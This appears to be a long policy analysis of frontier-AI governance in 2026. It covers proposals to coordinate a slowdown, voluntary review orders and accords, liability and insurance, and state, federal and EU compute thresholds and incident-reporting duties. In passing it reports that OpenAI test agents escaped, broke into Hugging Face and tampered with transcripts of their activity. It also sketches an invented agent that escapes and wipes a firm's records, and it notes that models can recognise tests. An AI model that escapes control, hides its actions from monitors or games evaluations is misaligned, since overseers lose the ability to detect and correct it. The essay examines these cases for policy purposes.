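In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The statement binds no company, but it is evidence that people who know the business well feel the pressure that the race model assumes.

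Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The pledges on evaluators are public promises that either company can withdraw.

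Coordinating the pace could be illegal, because competitors who agree to offer customers less may be forming a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

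The plaintiffs object to an agreement to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". Huamani reports that they do not object to a company slowing down alone. They will have to show that four executives who publicly praised similar ideas on the same day had made an agreement. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. President Trump was less receptive and called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

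The suspicion of a cartel has some basis, because a joint slowdown could save the companies a great deal of money on chips and protect them from newcomers. China Daily complained that Amodei's proposal excluded China, and compared it to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In the race model, an agreement among some of the teams also leaves the others in the race, and it could increase the enmity between the two groups.

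A law that applied to all domestic AI companies would avoid part of this difficulty. A company that slows down because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with its rivals, and it knows that its domestic competitors must slow down too. This argument for regulation applies even if every AI executive would prefer to be careful, which makes it stronger than the claim that they are unusually greedy.

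Companies could also do more safety work without slowing down, by diverting computing power from their customers. In the scenario where Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, extra safety research cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers give up about 11.5% of the services they would have received on the way to very advanced AI, mostly early on. If that is roughly right, a company could be considerably more careful and keep its technical lead, at some cost in revenue. But it is difficult to make a company keep a promise to do this. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligence over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year.

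### The voluntary review order

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

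Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the administration originally proposed a 90-day window and postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness. Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit, so developers can decline to take part. The order also gives officials no power to block a model that does badly on the test. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that helps people make pathogens could pass easily.

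Officials have carried out at least part of the order. They finalised the framework in August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports, and planned to discuss it with the companies, but they did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies that used it could also share models with foreign governments. Any limit on such sharing would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has done some of the best public testing.

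Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that wants government contracts may indeed find it hard to refuse a voluntary government request. But this pressure can disappear when the administration changes its mind, and while the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model was tested or whether it failed.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

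- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

If companies did all of this well, they would correct several weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found, particularly in governance. Whether they do it well depends mostly on the auditor. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure told MeriTalk in *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors would need the underlying records, including those showing how a model changed and what it did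 after release. Auditing is also getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. A company that falsely told customers it had an auditor might face a claim for deception, but that claim wouldn't cover the failure to have one. The signatories wrote only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the Accord's steps into law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, but they did not prevent the break-ins three years later.

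The Accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor is allowed to see.

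### Why the threat of a lawsuit deters too little

Instead of writing safety rules, a legislature can make companies liable for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Companies know more about their own models than a regulator does, and a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution that cost less than the damage it prevented.

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, which weakens liability as a deterrent. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. A $20 billion test that halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected damage to society by $50 billion but the company's expected loss by only $5 billion, so a company that considers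 only its shareholders' money will not run it.

Some precautions have no financial value to the company. A shutdown system that limited the damage to $2 trillion would save society $80 billion on average, but a catastrophe would bankrupt the company either way. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof". Very large companies are usually not judgment-proof, which is why liability works tolerably well for car makers, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the value of any company. Executives also care about their reputations and their lives, so the incentive to take precautions is somewhat stronger than the company's financial losses alone would create.

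### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect $10 trillion from a company after a catastrophe, but they can collect a smaller sum after a minor accident that reveals the same danger. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed adding punitive damages to the compensation in such cases, to charge the company for the much worse outcome it had risked.

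In the example, the company would not pay for $9 trillion of the possible damage, which at a 1% probability is an expected cost of $90 billion. Suppose the same carelessness has a 20% chance of first causing a small accident, such as a contained break-in that does $100 million of damage. If the court then awards $450 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected liability rises by $90 billion. The company now faces the full expected cost of its decision, and it can afford to pay the award.

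A court can use this method only if a model causes a small accident before it causes a catastrophe, so the method would not work for a model that behaved perfectly until then. If the chance of a small accident were only 5%, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, again more than the company is worth.

It also requires a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable for policy. A punitive award of $450 billion would be 4,500 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, while Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness. Legislation could change that requirement, but not the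 constitutional limit.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models that could do more damage. The company would then pay for some of the risk in advance, and the insurer would have its own money at stake. An insurer can charge careless companies more, inspect them or refuse to cover them, and it can also fund safety research.

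Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, describes insurers that encouraged box-ticking or underpriced policies to win customers. He concludes that a broad requirement to hold insurance would be poor policy. He prefers a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, with a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally owned by them jointly. He would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it owns alone, because the company would still carry the risk. His employer might benefit from more AI insurance, but it did not fund his article and would not obviously benefit from a monopoly owned by the developers.

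The nuclear industry has had a similar system since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The operator of each large US reactor must buy about $500 million of coverage from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable for damage above that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what further action to take.

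Sharing the cost of an accident gives every reactor operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers have a similar common interest, since a comparable accident would damage all their reputations. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers to share the cost, compared with more than 90 reactors. If six companies each contributed $100 billion, far more than any reactor operator pays, they would cover 6% of a $10 trillion loss.

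The cap also creates a legal version of the judgment-proof company problem, because operators have no financial reason to prevent damage above it. Japan's official estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster is roughly ten times the American limit. The United States can tolerate this partly because a federal regulator licenses each reactor and can shut it down. The nuclear precedent is therefore a good argument for using insurance alongside safety rules, but not in place of them.

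### The federal bills, and proving who caused the harm

Two proposals in Congress would let victims sue over the kind of harm that AI agents caused in 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat), and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat), would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Neither is law, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

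The bills suit cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was a company with lawyers and the agents belonged to a known developer. They would do less about an engineered virus or mass unemployment. Even after a hack, the victim must find out whose agent did it, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise that the agents in this case were its own.

Causation is harder to prove when a criminal uses a model. A civil claimant normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant. If an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success from 3% to 17%, about 82% of successful attacks would have failed without it, so a victim could win. If it raises the chance from 3% to 4%, the share is only 25%, so the developer owes nothing for the quarter of the damage that is due to its model. Under this test, a model has to at least double the danger before its developer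 is liable. A legislature could make developers pay in proportion to the danger they added, but that would require a reliable measurement of the added danger, which the biology trial with 153 novices could not provide.

Insurers face a similar lack of data, because no AI catastrophe has produced claims they could use to set a price. They also can't rely on spreading risk over many customers, because a flaw in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Nuclear insurers first sold cover without a record of serious accidents, but Congress had limited what they could lose. Without such a limit, AI insurers might refuse to cover the most capable models at any price. A law requiring insurance would then amount to a ban on those models, decided by underwriters rather than legislators.

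## How laws define the hazard and the systems covered

A law against a catastrophic hazard must define both the harm and the systems or companies that have to guard against it. The law can fail to prevent a disaster if it leaves out either that kind of harm or the model that causes it.

The three US states with frontier AI laws define the hazard and the systems covered in nearly the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, shares most of its wording with the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes closely matching definitions in New York's RAISE Act, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in all three states "materially identical". The U.S.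 House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), uses the states' wording with a few important changes. The EU AI Act instead has a category of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk".

| Text | Harm | Models covered | Later training counted | Companies with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society; no figures | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations | Training before release, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | No size test |
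| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Closely follows California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
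| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | California's figures, with cyber weapons added to the list | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification" | Over three years: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; top tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

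Article 3(65) of the EU Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. This definition could cover a very wide range of harms, but a company cannot easily tell where it stops. The US thresholds are clearer but more arbitrary. For example, an attack that kills 45 people and injures nobody else falls below them, even though any legislator would consider it serious.

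### The FRONTIER Act's definition, clause by clause

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The July definition still matters because most of it is already law in California.

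The definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so it covers dangers as well as disasters. A break-in that did little damage could therefore be evidence of a catastrophic risk. The definition sets no minimum probability, so an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 20% could disagree about whether a particular model's risk is "material".

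The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The definition covers models that no customer has used, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. Storage is a risk because thieves could copy a model that its developer had decided not to release.

Under the bill, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase the bill doesn't define. This appears to be easier to meet than the usual test in a damages claim, which requires the model to at least double the risk. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success by a third might therefore meet the bill's test.

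The harm must also meet one of two thresholds. Either more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. Property includes intangible things, such as software and data, but the bill excludes falls in the value of shares. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive's resignation in November 2026. If a rogue model caused a similar fall, none of it would count towards the $1 billion.

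The harm must arise from "a single incident". The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the same two sponsors' June draft did not have this requirement, so they added it within weeks. The bill doesn't define an incident, so if agents used one flaw to rob 1,000 companies of $2 million each, it is unclear whether the $2 billion loss would count as one incident or a thousand. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California's law with the EU Act that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents when each is below the threshold.

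In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

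California and Illinois list the same kinds of conduct, except that they refer to "expert-level" help with weapons and leave out cyber weapons. If a criminal gang directed a model through every step of a cyberattack, the second item would not apply because the model would have human oversight. The federal bill could still cover the attack under the first item, but the state definitions might not. This gap is serious because models have quickly become better at attacking networks. Murder and theft, which fall under the second item, normally require intent, and none of these texts explains how to find intent in a model.

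Lastly, the bill excludes risk from lawful federal activity, from software combinations in which the model made no material difference, and from information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The last exclusion is a version of marginal risk. A developer can cite a library book in its defence but not a rival's chatbot, so the baseline does not rise with every new release.

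### Three invented cases

In the first case, a small group wants to make a dangerous bacterium. Its cultures keep dying, and a frontier model works out why from the group's photographs and notes. The group releases the bacterium in a railway station, and 300 people become seriously ill. The case fits the definition because the number of victims is high enough, there is a single incident, and advice about one group's failed cultures was hardly available to the public. If the model had only repeated a textbook protocol, the developer would have a good defence.

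The developer would have an even stronger argument that the bill didn't apply if the model were a specialised tool for designing proteins, even though the same 300 people would be just as ill. The bill covers only foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks.

In the second example, a company leaves an agent running overnight to test its own network. The agent gets out, breaks into a payments firm and wipes its records, costing $1.4 billion in total. Nobody was supervising the agent, so its conduct is on the list. But suppose $600 million of the cost is for destroyed data and equipment, and the other $800 million is for lost business. A court might well decide that sales a firm never made are not "damage to, or loss of, property". Only $600 million would then count, which is short of $1 billion.

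In the third case, companies use frontier models to replace two million office workers over three years. If each had earned $60,000 a year, they would lose $120 billion in annual wages, many times the bill's threshold. The case would still meet none of the bill's criteria, because wages are not property, nobody need have died, three years of dismissals are not a single incident, and replacing staff is not on the list. The June draft separately required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, but the FRONTIER Act has no such section.

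The EU's definition might cover the third case, because unemployment on that scale affects society as a whole. But the EU's code of practice for these models concentrates on four other risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

### Counting training compute

The definitions of harm apply only to models that cross a threshold, and in all five texts the threshold involves training compute. A common approximation is

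training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for them only that fraction counts.

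Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of the American one. If the developer then uses 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, which exceeds both thresholds.

The model crosses the US compute threshold only because the California, Illinois and New York texts count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. In the EU, a recital that guides how courts read the AI Act counts compute used before release for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

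The federal bill also lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its catch-all phrase, "other substantial modification", is badly drafted. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Neither uses much training compute, so the phrase adds little to the count, and a new training method other than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might not be covered.

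Counting the computing used to train a model is harder when two companies contribute to it. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25. The resulting model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. A court could attribute the total to the second company, or find that the model has no frontier developer.

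McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the American threshold to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The threshold is now in state law.

### Where compute fails as a measure

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable measure of a model's abilities as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and about 6 × 10^24 in four. A model with that ability would fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the EU's in the fourth year.

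Legislators expected their thresholds to become outdated. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature, in either direction. Under the federal bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could increase the threshold by regulation, which is quicker than passing a law, but could not lower it. That power would be useful if computing became so cheap that harmless models exceeded the threshold, but Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models if they became dangerous.

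Developers can also copy abilities from a large model into a small one through distillation, in which the small "student" model learns from the answers of the large "teacher". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that distillation can give the student new patterns of reasoning, although somebody still has to build the teacher. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold. Because the student is a new model and not a modified version of the teacher, the US texts do not clearly count the teacher's training toward the student's total.

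The EU's rule on synthetic data counts the operations used to generate the data toward the student's total, but the student could still stay well under the 10^25 threshold. If the teacher had 200 billion parameters, generating those 10 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, bringing the student's total to 5.8 × 10^24.

Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model does when people use it. Ravindran and colleagues describe OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. For a 200-billion-parameter model, writing that much text would take about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.14% of the 3.6 × 10^25 in the earlier example. Reading the text that agents send each other would add to this, perhaps a lot. Even if a law counted the computing used to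 write the text, the total would barely rise. The way the agents used the model changed the result, and no developer can predict every arrangement that its customers will try.

None of the five texts would cover specialised systems, such as the 2022 medicine-design model that could also design biochemical weapons. California's legislature acknowledged part of this gap in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation.

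These faults make compute a poor measure of danger, but it is easier to defend as a simple way to decide whose models need a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while there is still time to plan precautions, and there are few enough very large training runs for a regulator to track. California tells its reviewers to favour definitions that companies can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. Compute is simple to apply early, but it is harder for outsiders to verify when companies keep their figures secret. Schwab and colleagues, for example, had to rely on outside estimates to conclude that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had not reached 10^26.

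### Thresholds by capability and by company size

A law can instead measure the capabilities that worry people. The EU AI Act does this in principle, because its legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that it does. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model does not present systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it does present such risk. This covers distilled models better than any American text does, provided that the Commission finds out about them.

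Capability is much harder to measure than compute. A law with a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have either covered or exempted GPT-6 Astra on the same day, depending on the software around the model. A law would have to specify the test, the software, the budget and the number of attempts, and developers would soon train for whatever it specified. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. The biggest problem is that a model can't be tested before it is trained, so a company would learn whether the law applied only after doing the training that the law was supposed to make safer. A company might even prefer to test less thoroughly so that its model isn't covered.

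This may help explain why rules on AI capabilities are rare. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, which include the EU but not the US or China, prohibitions concern what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

Company size is the easiest criterion to check, because firms already keep accounts. A size threshold is meant to spare small developers the cost of compliance. Obernolte's office gave a similar reason in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, saying that the bill focuses oversight "on the largest developers and most advanced models". But a threshold based on revenue can miss a new laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a very capable model before it has sold anything.

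The federal bill adds a spending test but still doesn't cover such a laboratory, because a company must also meet the revenue test. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to four hypothetical companies that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $8 billion of AI spending over three years | Basic tier | Basic tier |
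| Revenue of $450 million last year and $700 million over three years, $3 billion of AI spending | Basic tier | Large |
| Revenue of $6 billion last year and $9 billion over three years, $9 billion of AI spending | Large | Large |
| Revenue of $20 billion last year and $35 billion over three years, $30 billion of AI spending | Large | Very large |

The first company may well be the most reckless of the four, since it has no customers to lose and its investors are waiting for a product. It still has some duties, but not the heavier ones of the higher tiers. If the bill required either revenue or spending above the threshold, the company would count as large. The bill does include affiliates' revenue and spending, so a rich company cannot avoid counting as large by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

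The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI spending, so a company just below the $10 billion threshold could enter the strictest tier by testing its models more thoroughly. This effect is probably small, but it would be easy to remove. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead used the cost of training a single model, with a threshold of $100 million. Training cost is a better measure of the hazard than a company's total AI spending, although the cost of training a model of a given ability falls over time, as does the compute needed.

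Requiring a company to meet several thresholds before a law covers it doesn't solve the problem, because each threshold gives the company another way to avoid coverage. A law that covers any company meeting at least one threshold, such as high compute or a designated capability, leaves fewer gaps but makes it harder for a company to know whether it is covered. That tradeoff seems reasonable for rules about catastrophes, provided that the duties at the lowest tier are light.

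### Terms without an agreed meaning

Some critics object that legislators are regulating things nobody can define. Ravindran and colleagues found five competing uses of "frontier AI". Three refer to different sets of models: those that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, those with dangerous capabilities, and those above a compute threshold. A fourth combines ability with size, and a fifth treats the term as hype that distracts from present harms. For "general-purpose AI", Schwab and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 28 definitions that found no convergence, and three-quarters of the binding instruments in their own survey did not define the term.

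The term "systemic risk" came from finance, where the Bank for International Settlements uses it for disruption to financial services that could seriously damage the wider economy. The EU's definition for AI includes harm to health and fundamental rights, so a banker and an AI regulator could disagree about whether the same event is a systemic risk.

A statute can work despite this kind of disagreement, because legislators can define its terms however they need to. California could have called its frontier models "category A models" without changing anyone's duties. Vagueness does more damage in terms that decide whether a duty applies, such as "high-impact capabilities" in EU law or "meaningful human oversight" in California law. Companies will interpret these terms in their own favour until a regulator or court stops them.

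The choice of meaning also affects which models remain covered. If "frontier" means the best models of the moment, a model leaves the category once enough rivals overtake it, even if its capabilities haven't changed. A fixed compute threshold keeps that model in, but the category grows every year and may eventually include many models that nobody considers advanced. The federal bill would let an official keep the category small by raising the threshold, which would release older models, so the official should first have to show that those models are safe.

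## Duties to disclose, report and be audited

These laws mostly require the developers they cover to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and tell officials when something goes wrong. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires audits. A large developer could therefore probably use one set of documents to meet most of the requirements of all three.

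| Law | Starts | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York |
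| EU AI Act | August 2025; Commission can fine from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Mostly a year after enactment | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |

### One company's year

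One example is a company with $20 billion in annual revenue that plans to release one new frontier model in 2028. All three state laws will apply in full that year unless Congress has overridden them.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the companies it covers to publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that follow, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. Each company must comply with its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company chooses the thresholds itself, and nobody has to approve them.

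The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the new model. The report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A system card, a document that many developers already publish with a model, is enough if it contains all this. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The company may black out trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

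No official has to approve the report either. A company could report that its model might help people make nerve gas, release the model the same day, and still meet its duty to disclose. It would break the law only if its own framework ruled out the release.

Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The Hugging Face break-in showed why this duty is useful.

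Employees may know about dangers that the company leaves out of its reports. California forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, but only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties.

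According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and checks whether it has complied with its framework. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work, and compares it to the audits that large online platforms undergo in the EU.

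If the company also sells its model in Europe, it has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act leaves most of the detail to the voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days to report some other harms. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines.

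The company could owe the EU up to $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum fine for a single violation would be less than half an hour's revenue.

### Which incidents count

OpenAI's July break-in shows how narrow California's reporting duty is. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
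- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three items probably do not apply to the break-in, even though most people would call it a loss of control. It caused no known injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

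The fourth might apply, because the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception. OpenAI could still argue that the tampering did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, leaves out the requirement of death or injury. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, and so would any theft of its weights. This is a considerable improvement, since a near miss is the best chance to learn about a danger before anybody dies.

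The federal deadline is also shorter, at 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, so the federal bill would have given it until 23 July. If the incident counted in California, OpenAI had until 4 August there. Neither deadline would have shortened the nine days before OpenAI noticed, as only better monitoring could have done that.

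### The compliance record so far

The duty to publish a framework is the easiest to check, and most of the leading companies had written theirs before any law required it. California's legislature found in 2025 that publishing a framework was already an industry practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public. Stelling and colleagues gave twelve of these frameworks low scores, which supports that finding. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

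Incidents are much harder to count. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how many reports California has received, or whether any came from OpenAI. The public has learned far more from METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face break-in than it is likely to learn from an anonymised summary.

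Investigations and the Commission's requests for information can also stay confidential, so a lack of public cases would not show that companies were complying or that regulators were inactive. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has had the power to fine for about four months. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. It is therefore too early to tell whether penalties change what companies do.

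### Rules that companies write for themselves

One complaint about these laws is that they hold a company only to its own promises. One company might promise to stop work on any model that can design a new virus, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both build such a model and carry on, California can fine the first company up to $1 million, but the second has not clearly broken any promise, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

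The first company could also have weakened its promise beforehand, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. SB 53 would only have required the company to publish and justify the change.

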